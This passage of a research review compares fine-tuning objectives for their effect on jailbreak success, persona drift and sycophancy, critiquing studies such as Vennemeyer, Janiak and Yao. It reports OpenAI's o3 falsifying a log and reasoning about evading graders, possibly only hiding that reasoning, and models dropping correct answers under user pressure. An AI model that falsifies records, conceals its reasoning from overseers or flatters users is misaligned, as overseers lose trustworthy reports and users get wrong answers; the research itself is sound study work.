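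Prompts can also be dependent, because answers to paraphrases of the same question resemble each other. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest with six paraphrases each, and so treated each question as the unit of analysis. To check for noise, Kaplan sampled every model twice and compared the two samples. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. With reasoning on, the method could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, and on another model, it could detect only changes of at least 6.5 to 11 points, so a finding of "no change" there does not rule out a moderate change.

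### Transfer and persistence

A difference that shows up on new tasks may still be only a change in confidence. Suppose a model chooses between the user's wrong answer and the right one, and gives the user's answer a probability of 0.6. Training that sharpens every preference by doubling its log-odds raises this to 0.69. On a test full of such questions, measured sycophancy rises by nine points, although the model favours the same answers as before. But where the model gave the user's answer a probability of 0.4, sharpening lowers it to 0.31, whereas a real shift toward the user would raise the probability in both cases.

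Style is harder to separate, because most tests use another model as judge. As Kaplan points out, a judge's constant bias cancels out when it affects the scores of both models equally. It does not cancel out if one objective produces longer or warmer answers and the judge scores warmth as flattery. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect when six models judged one another's transcripts of real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges rated it, mainly through style. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most natural. Using judges from different model families and rewriting answers to a common length and tone would reduce this risk when comparing objectives.

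Format also threatens premise 2, because a new task in the old format only partly tests transfer. In the model Donnelly and colleagues built, the section sign appeared on 1.5% of the original requests in one safety benchmark and on 18.9% of its multiple-choice questions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on surface cues like format and more on the situation described. Changing a test's format may therefore be enough to check a small model but not a large one.

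Rephrasing and pressure, the first parts of premise 3, are easy to test. Kaplan's experiment suggests varying the reasoning setting too, since a difference that disappears with reasoning on may return with it off. The results of further training are harder to interpret. In one test of OpenAI's o3, which tempts the model to falsify a log, the rate of bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between late reinforcement learning and the released model, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down bad reasons.

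A difference that disappears under further training might still have been a difference in disposition, just as a new glass joint was fragile before annealing made it less so. Failure on this part of premise 3 shows that the objective's effect did not last, which matters much more to a developer who plans to train the model further than to one about to release it.

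## Comparing objectives on the same data

Vennemeyer and colleagues trained models with six objectives, using the same task data and token budgets. They conclude that the choice of objective has little effect on safety in short training runs but becomes a main influence in longer ones. Their averages support only part of that conclusion, and another comparison from 2026 ranks DPO and ORPO in the opposite order.

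### The design

The experiment fine-tunes five small open models that already follow instructions: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. The objectives are SFT, DPO, ORPO, KL-regularised SFT, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. The training data come from GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), the engineering questions in SuperGPQA (a graduate-level exam), and two sets of open-ended questions, one on law and one on cybersecurity. None of these sets is meant to teach harmful behaviour. Each run stops after a fixed number of tokens, between 25,000 and 800,000. Every run uses LoRA adapters of the same size, a batch of two examples and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

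Vennemeyer and colleagues measure capability by accuracy on the mathematics and engineering questions. For the open-ended questions, another language model grades each answer from 1 to 100 against a reference answer. They measure attack success with five kinds of adversarial prompt from the StrongREJECT benchmark. These prompts disguise a harmful request or pressure the model to answer it, and a classifier judges the replies. They also give the models questionnaire items on the "Dark Triad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and record the probability each model assigns to the answer typical of the trait.

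### Conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting

In conditional fine-tuning, the developer places a control token $c$, such as a marker for "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

In conditional training, the model learns to link each kind of answer to a marker, and the developer supplies the safe marker during use. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining in 2023. In the six-way comparison, only the conditional models get a marker at test time. A low attack success rate could therefore be due to the marker masking a tendency that the weights still have, and checking this would require testing the models without it.

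In inoculation prompting, the training prompts explicitly ask for a behaviour the developer does not want, and the request is left out at test time. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on GSM8K problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated chat requests in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, though still often in capitals.

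The SFT loss may explain why this works. Suppose the starting model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01. The loss on that word is 4.6, and training changes the model a lot to reduce it. With the instruction in the prompt, the probability might be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, so the model learns little about speaking Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by inoculating with a prompt whose meaning depended on an invented fact. The prompt worked only after they had taught the model the fact.

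Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. In one, a model learns to praise users who have solved a mathematics problem correctly, and as a side effect learns to agree with users who are wrong. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, but small changes in wording could weaken the effect. Telling the model to "behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that misbehaviour can also return in inoculated models under some system prompts.

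Vennemeyer and colleagues use the method outside its usual setting, because their training answers contain no bad behaviour for an instruction to account for. They add requests for faults such as reward hacking or a logical fallacy to half of the prompts, but do not say whether they changed the answers to match. If the answers stayed correct, the model was trained on many examples of ignoring a request to misbehave. This might well make the model harder to attack, but by a different mechanism from the one in the Spanish example.

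Earlier results give little reason to expect a consistent gain in robustness. Wichers and colleagues also applied inoculation to clean data and found no significant loss in task performance. They tested compliance with harmful requests only in models trained on flawed data. Inoculation slightly lowered compliance in two cases, raised it in one and made no significant difference in another.

### Attack success by objective

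At budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 tokens, attack success differed little between objectives, and the results grouped mainly by model family. By 400,000 tokens, the five models had begun to group by objective instead. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, the Llama model trained with ORPO had a slightly lower attack success rate than the one trained with inoculation prompting (8.7% against 9.3%), but its accuracy was much lower (60.0% against 73.5%).

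Vennemeyer and colleagues say that attack success rises most steeply with SFT and DPO, and that inoculation prompting is never worse than either. They recommend inoculation as a practical default and ORPO for large budgets. They also report the following attack success rates for Llama, averaged over all attacks and budgets, in per cent with 95% intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Law | Cybersecurity |
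|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised SFT | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

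On GSM8K, SFT has a lower rate than every objective except ORPO, and KL regularisation, which should limit the damage, has the highest. This conflicts with the text, and averaging over budgets cannot explain why. Averaging would shrink a difference that appears only in long runs, but if all six objectives start at about the same level and SFT rises fastest, SFT must still have the highest average. The conflict may arise partly because the clearest plot of the divergence covers only one of the five attacks.

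The figures at 800,000 tokens, the largest budget, make the difficulty worse. ORPO's rate there is 8.7%, above its average of 6.8%, while inoculation prompting's rate is 9.3%, below its average of 10.1%. If these figures cover the same attacks, the gap between the two objectives should have widened as the budget grew, but it was only 0.6 percentage points at the largest budget, compared with 3.3 on average.

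If the intervals in the GSM8K column are independent, KL regularisation exceeds SFT by 3.0 points (interval 1.0 to 5.0), and ORPO is below SFT by 1.7 points (interval 0.1 to 3.3). Six objectives make fifteen pairs, so one result as marginal as ORPO's advantage over SFT would be unsurprising even if the objectives did not differ. ORPO's lead over KL regularisation is much less likely to be noise. The difference between SFT and inoculation is within the noise, so the table does not support a claim that either is safer than the other.

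On the other three datasets, the intervals all overlap. The averages over those three run from 11.6% to 12.2%. SFT has the highest, which fits the paper's account, but the difference is far smaller than the width of any interval. ORPO's advantage therefore depends on GSM8K. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not say whether they repeated runs with different random seeds. If they did not, the intervals leave out the variation between runs, and even the differences that look secure are less certain than the intervals suggest.

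The "large" budgets are also small by ordinary standards. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, and at roughly 150 to 200 tokens for a problem with its answer, 800,000 tokens is less than one pass through them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained for five passes, using SFT with LoRA on GSM8K and other benign data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended near where they had started. The researchers asked harmful questions without adversarial prompts and used a different judge, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a rise over the first 800,000 tokens may reverse with more training.

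Even the direction of the overall change can depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, the Llama model of Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set of harmful questions, but more often on another.

### Persona scores

The objectives divide differently on the persona results. When Llama was trained on GSM8K, its Dark Triad scores stayed close to the starting model's at small and medium token budgets. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, they rose under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, most of all under SFT. They did not change measurably at any budget under ORPO or KL regularisation. Scores drifted less after training on the legal questions, and ORPO and KL regularisation were again among the steadiest.

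Robustness to attack and stability of persona do not go together. KL regularisation has the worst average attack success on GSM8K but one of the steadiest personas. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation helps only when a prompt resembles a known kind of misuse, which the questionnaire does not. This split is a reason to doubt that either score measures a general "alignment" that objectives raise or lower.

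Scores on six further tests, covering truthfulness, gender bias, toxicity and emotional understanding, stayed mostly flat for most objectives, so the rise in Dark Triad answers was not part of a general decline. But the questions in TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test, cover common misconceptions without having a user argue for one, so a flat score doesn't show whether ORPO makes a model more sycophantic. Adding questions about benign traits from the same questionnaire collection could show whether SFT changed the character a model presents or only how it answers short questions about itself.

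The KL result is also odd because the penalty's coefficient is only 0.001. A divergence of 10 from the starting model adds 0.01 to the loss, while the SFT loss on one answer in the first section's worked example was 20. Unless the code scales the two terms differently, KL-regularised SFT should behave almost exactly like SFT, but the two differ on attack success and persona, in opposite directions. Either the implementation differs from the description, or single runs vary enough to produce gaps of this size.

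### Other differences between the conditions

The task data was the same for every objective, but the information about what to avoid was not. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO, while SFT and KL-regularised SFT had no such examples. ORPO's robustness could therefore come from its loss, the unsafe answers or both. DPO also used unsafe answers and did worse, which suggests that they are not sufficient, but this does not show that ORPO would have done well without them.

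The token budget may also have been less equal than it appears. A preference pair contains two answers, and the paper does not specify whether both count towards the budget. If they do, ORPO used fewer problems than SFT for the same number of tokens. That could explain ORPO's lower accuracy, which Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising two terms at once. It might also have left the original safety training more intact.

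They also did not tune the settings for each method. All six objectives share one learning rate, but a rate that suits one loss can be too high or too low for another. They do not report the value of DPO's $\beta$.

The printed losses leave out DPO's reference model and ORPO's odds ratio. If the starting model gives a safe answer a log-probability of −30 and an unsafe one −100, DPO's margin with the reference model starts at zero and its loss at 0.693. Without the reference model, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin starts at 7 and the loss at about 0.001, so the pair would contribute almost nothing to training. Standard training libraries include the missing terms, and the printed formulas may be shorthand. But if the code follows them, the experiment compares variants of DPO and ORPO rather than the standard methods.

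### A comparison that reverses the ranking

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared a partly overlapping set of methods. They started from one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and trained it further with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. The training data combined general instructions from AlpacaFarm with about 10,800 examples from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. A sixth condition, best-of-N, left the SFT model's weights unchanged, sampled 16 answers from it and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest.

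The main safety measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful questions to which a model gives a harmful answer. A much larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with it on 98.4% of a sample. The table gives these rates as percentages at a sampling temperature of 1. PKU-SafeRLHF is the dataset used in training, and BeaverTails and DataAdvisor supply questions from outside it.

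| Method | LLaMA: PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA: BeaverTails | LLaMA: DataAdvisor | Qwen2: PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2: BeaverTails | Qwen2: DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 17.4 | 0.4 | 83.4 |
| Best-of-N | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
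| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |

On LLaMA, DPO and PPO are clearly the safest of the four trained methods, and ORPO is the weakest. ORPO fails on only 8.5% of questions from the training source but on more than 40% of new ones, so an evaluation restricted to the training source would have missed most of the difference. DPO refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests in the three instruction-following tests, so its safety did not come from refusing everything. Its answers were long, though, and the judge rated PPO as better at balancing brevity with constructive alternatives when refusing.

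The ranking of DPO and KTO depends on the starting model. On Qwen2, KTO is safest, and DPO falls close to ORPO on BeaverTails, at 42.4% against 47.6%. (SFT's 0.4% on BeaverTails is hard to explain given its 83.4% on DataAdvisor.) ORPO's position below both DPO and KTO is more consistent, but the evidence covers only two models, and the intervals for each come from resampling the prompts, not from repeating the training run.

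Another problem is that the SFT baseline never saw the safety data, so its poor scores aren't evidence about imitation as an objective. A fair baseline would be the SFT model trained further, again with SFT, on the preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. Best-of-N is a more useful control because it uses the same reward model as PPO. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model lowered false acceptance on BeaverTails only from 58.1% to 45.3%, while training against it with PPO lowered the rate to 17.9%. Much of PPO's gain therefore came from raising the probability of answers that the SFT model rarely produced.

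ORPO came out best in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study and worst of the trained methods in Janiak and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies tested different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues taught mathematics to models that already had safety training, so an objective did well if it preserved their refusals. Janiak and colleagues began with a model that answered most harmful questions from unfamiliar sources, so an objective did well if it taught the model refusals that generalised. ORPO combines imitation with a lightly weighted contrast, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that the imitation term limits its generalisation. A method that changes behaviour only modestly could be good at preserving safety but poor at creating it. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by running the two tasks with the same models and settings.

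### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Giving each objective the same information is the hardest condition to meet, because a contrastive loss needs rejected answers and SFT does not use them. One way to address this is to vary the content of the rejected answers separately from the loss. Researchers could train models with DPO and ORPO, once using unsafe rejected answers and once using answers that are merely wrong. If the ORPO model resisted attacks only when the rejected answers were unsafe, its resistance would be due to those examples. Conditional fine-tuning could provide the same information through imitation, since it can train on both answers in a pair under different markers.

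Training each method on the same number of tokens is easier to arrange, but that number can be defined in several ways. If every token in a pair counts, the contrastive methods train on fewer prompts than the others. Matching the number of prompts instead means they train on more text and use more computation. A study can report both comparisons if it saves enough checkpoints to compare the models at either point.

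Training procedure and tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with several preference losses and had a judge model compare the answers with those of a reference model. ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons in its original form, which combines imitation and a contrast term in a single stage. It won 24.1% when they applied only the contrast term after a separate SFT stage, while DPO won 23.4%. Changing the procedure therefore raised ORPO's win rate by more than nine points and left it within one point of DPO's. On a summarisation task, adding and tuning a $\beta$ parameter raised the win rate of ASFT, a related method, by 43.4 points.

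These results concern the quality of answers, not safety, but they show how misleading an untuned comparison can be. Janiak and colleagues used different learning rates, and ORPO's was eight times DPO's, but they searched for a good setting only for PPO, adjusting its KL penalty to keep false refusals down. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each method the same search, over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

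A comparison could also match how far each objective moves the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on new tasks with SFT and with GRPO, using dozens of settings for each. Among the best trade-offs each method reached, the GRPO models kept more of their old skills than the SFT models at equal accuracy on the new task. The KL divergence between the starting and final models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

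In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise that divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. These results suggest that forgetting depended largely on which answers the model learned to give, rather than on the objective itself, and on-policy training favours answers near the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52, and more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both papers measure lost skills, and safety behaviour may respond differently.

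Holding distance fixed also changes the question. If an objective preserves refusals because it moves the model less, comparing only models that have moved equally far removes the effect a developer would want to know about. That comparison is still right for testing whether the form of the loss has an effect beyond distance. Holding information and tuning effort fixed, as in the earlier conditions, causes less of this problem because both are chosen before training, while distance is partly a result of it.

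Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for comparing models at a set level of capability, which is closer to how developers choose models. They tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts LoRA's changes after training to preserve safety. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint reached only 49.7% accuracy with 2.5% harmful answers, while the most accurate reached 67.8% with 3.2%. SafeLoRA's measured loss of accuracy is therefore 18.8 points or 0.7 points, depending on which checkpoint is compared with ordinary LoRA.

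Comparing ORPO with inoculation prompting at 800,000 tokens has the same problem, because the models differ in capability, with accuracies of 60.0% and 73.5%. A matched comparison would measure the attack success rates of ORPO's final model and an earlier inoculated checkpoint with about 60% accuracy, or would first train ORPO further until its accuracy equaled the inoculated model's.

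## Sycophancy as deference and as giving way to pushback

Researchers disagree about whether language models become sycophantic in pretraining or in fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to Ethan Perez and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters, but instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist then ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

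The best-known case against preference training comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset on 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The study shows that preference data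 can reward agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement starts with that data, because all five assistants had already been fine-tuned.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Perez and Wei put the user's view in the same prompt as the question, and a model shows deference if it moves toward that view. In the "Are you sure?" test, the user objects after the model answers, and the model gives way to pushback if it drops its answer.

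### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues measured both behaviours in 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints form five lineages: OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral, and two that share the Llama 3.1 base model (Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3). The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU. The researchers asked each question once on its own and once with an added sentence that named an option, such as "I think the answer is B." They then measured the probability the model gave to each letter at the point where the answer begins.

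Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer to the bare question, $s$ the added sentence and $x$ the option it names. With $p_0$ for the probabilities before the sentence and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ for those after it,

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat{a} \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

The gap is the log-odds of the model's original answer over the suggested answer, $x$, and the push is how much the sentence lowers those log-odds. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

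Suppose a user says "I think the answer is B" on two questions, and each time this lowers the log-odds of the model's original answer over B by 2, which divides the odds by about 7.4. On the first question, the odds go from about 2.7 to 1 for the original answer to about 2.7 to 1 for B, so the model switches to B. On the second, they start at about 148 to 1 and fall to about 20 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. The effect on the odds was the same both times, but a benchmark that counts changed answers would record sycophancy only on the first question. A model that starts out more confident can therefore change its answers less often without being any less influenced by the user.

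Post-training makes models' answers much firmer. Yao and colleagues found that it increased the top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked answer by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Within a checkpoint, the amount by which a plain opinion shifted the model differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. The lead varied far more, so it largely determined how often the model changed its answer.

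De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar result with 56 models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a true answer and a plausible false one, then applied eight kinds of pressure toward the false one, from a hesitant user to an expert or a bribe. Five control sentences that carried social context but endorsed no answer flipped under 1% of answers. On identical items, the instruction-tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time and their base models 23.3%. The true answer's median lead over the false one was 10.75 log-odds units higher in the tuned models, but pressure also moved them 2.67 units further toward the false answer than it moved the base models.

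Such raw figures can mislead because, if fine-tuning only sharpens every preference, the lead and the push grow by the same factor and the same answers flip. De Marez and colleagues found that leads were spread 3.9 times as widely in the tuned models. When they divided by each model's own spread, the lead still rose by 1.10 standard deviations, while sensitivity to pressure showed no clear change (0.15, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.49). The tuned models resisted pressure better because their leads were larger, not because they were less sensitive to it. Yao and colleagues compare raw log-odds, so sharpening may also explain some of the growth they report in the push after post-training.

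The protection is also less dependable than the average suggests. De Marez and colleagues compared each model's flip rate under its most damaging kind of pressure, and the tuned model did better in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The average gain holds up when they resample the 87 questions, but not when they resample the pairs of models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results, with tuned models more stable in 77.8% of matched comparisons. In both studies, "instruction-tuned" means whatever a developer released at the end of its pipeline, so neither can show whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning made the models firmer.

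### Deference in base models

To see where deference begins, Yao and colleagues varied who makes the claim and how strongly, and ranked the sentences by their average push. They checked ten pairwise comparisons in each base model and its released descendant. For example, "I insist the answer is X" has a larger push than "I think the answer might be X", and a professor has a larger push than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction agreed in 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons, five lineages, four datasets), so base models already rank these sentences much as their descendants do.

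The 200 cases are not independent evidence, because both Llama lineages share one base model and some comparisons follow from others. For example, if an insistent user has more effect than a professor who "said" the answer, and that professor has more effect than one who "insisted", then the user must also have more effect than the insistent professor. Three of the ten comparisons only show that asserting an answer has more effect than mentioning it.

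Mentioning an option has a considerable effect by itself. The sentence "One of the listed options is X" doesn't endorse X, but its effect ranged from half the effect of the professor's statement to all of it. In base models, the unreliable stranger's statement had about the same effect as a bare mention, while a statement from the professor or the user added roughly one unit of log-odds. Part of what looks like deference in a base model is therefore a tendency to repeat a letter it has just read. The effect of post-training on these differences depended on the recipe. The differences between sources became several times larger in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed within the base model's range in both Llama lineages. Every lineage began to discount the unreliable source slightly after post-training.

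Evidence from inside the network also suggests that fine-tuning adjusts a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) behind agreement in Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The ten strongest heads in the late layers had almost the same average effect in both versions, 0.117 and 0.118. The ten strongest heads in the early layers of the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

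Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, however, concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) that fine-tuning is largely responsible for these biases. They tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier answer. The Llama 3.1 base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one on 11 prompt pairs, while the Instruct version did so on 5,953. Three other base models also almost never switched, but the Qwen2.5 base model switched more often than its tuned version. In OLMo 2, the switching rate on questions the model could answer correctly rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

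These counts depend heavily on the prompt format. Both versions of each model received the same prompts in a chat format, which base models handle badly. Llama's base model held or gave up a correct answer on only 3,173 pairs, compared with 12,686 for Instruct. The smaller number of pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because 11 out of 3,173 is still a tiny share. But a base model that can barely answer in a chat format may not react normally to a hint in that format.

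Three of the same researchers, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), tested this directly in *Many Biases, One Circuit* and revised the conclusion. They gave base and tuned models the same questions both as plain text and in chat format. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model switched to the suggested wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

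| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, tuning seems to create sycophancy in four of the six models. In plain text, it lowers the rate in five, significantly in four. The rate rises in OLMo 2, but the increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of the probabilities it gives the answer letters. Some of the chat results are based on as few as 31 questions, because the base models got so few right.

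Yao and colleagues also put base models in chat format, yet found that a hint clearly swayed their answers. The results may differ because they started the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which prompts even a base model to give a letter. If so, the chat format hides the base model's disposition to follow a hint.

Very little training removes that mask. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned Llama's base model with SFT on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. On questions where Llama 3.1 Instruct gives in, the fine-tuned model followed the cue 86 to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on thousands of times as many examples. Two hundred coding examples had nearly the same effect. Even without training, placing eight unrelated turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%.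 SFT can therefore bring out sycophancy that is absent from its training examples, and the jump at SFT in OLMo 2 may reflect deference the model already had, which appeared as it learned to answer in a chat.

### Capitulation in conversation

To test capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They divided each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness, measured by the size of the lead. The base models mostly kept their answers. The Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models dropped at most 20% of the answers in any fifth, and the Qwen2.5 base model dropped more than 20% only in its two least firm fifths. The released post-trained models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Each post-trained checkpoint gave way more often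 than its base model at every level of firmness, with some exceptions on a dataset that had only two options per question.

A reply that names another answer has a much larger effect. "I think the answer is X" flipped 12–52% of the items the post-trained models knew when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Holding an answer firmly did little to prevent this. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers after each stage of post-training, though Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its own.

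Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence would give up firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones. They attribute the compliance to post-training, but Llama 3.1's base model also changed about half of its answers, however firmly it held them. Their argument that models start giving way only after post-training is therefore stronger for bare objections than for replies that name an alternative answer.

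The base models' results are hard to interpret even for the bare objection. The conversations used only the chat format, and the team left out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. A base model that repeats its earlier letter appears to stand firm, but it may only be continuing a pattern in the text.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found much more capitulation in base models. Each answer was followed by rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. The base models of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 gave up correct answers 59 to 78% of the time, compared with 51 to 61% for the SFT checkpoints. These rebuttals contain claims and reasons, so they may trigger the same deference as a claim placed before the question. That would fit both results, but the studies also differ in models, question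 formats and scoring. Giving the same base models both kinds of reply would test the explanation directly.

There is also some evidence that deference and giving way to pushback depend partly on the same components, even if they appear at different stages of training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* identified a few attention heads that make models follow hints in the prompt, then replaced the output of those heads while a user challenged a correct answer. This reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama 3.1 8B, while replacing random heads reversed at most 3%.

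Nearly all the conversational evidence from Yao and colleagues comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters giving single-token answers in two-turn conversations. They also tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters on single prompts, and the effect was no smaller. Reasoning before answering could matter more than size. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that Tülu 3 8B followed misleading cues on 84% of arithmetic problems when it answered directly, but on 10% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, where there is less to recompute, reasoning lowered the rate only from 92% to 64%.

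### The same stages with opposite effects

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but their capitulation rates changed differently across these stages. Under the bare objection, Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, at every level of certainty, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each of the three stages. The training objective alone therefore does not determine whether a model capitulates more or less, and these results contradict any general claim that DPO raises or lowers capitulation. The models also differ in their starting weights and training data, and Yao and colleagues cannot tell which factor is responsible for the different results.

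Yang and colleagues studied the same question in nine comparisons, testing three models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks cover the escalating rebuttals, agreement with a user's opinions, and flattering or evasive personal advice. The preference stage raised the score in four comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points, and three of them were in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues also saw OLMo 3's rate more than double at the DPO stage on a different test of agreement.

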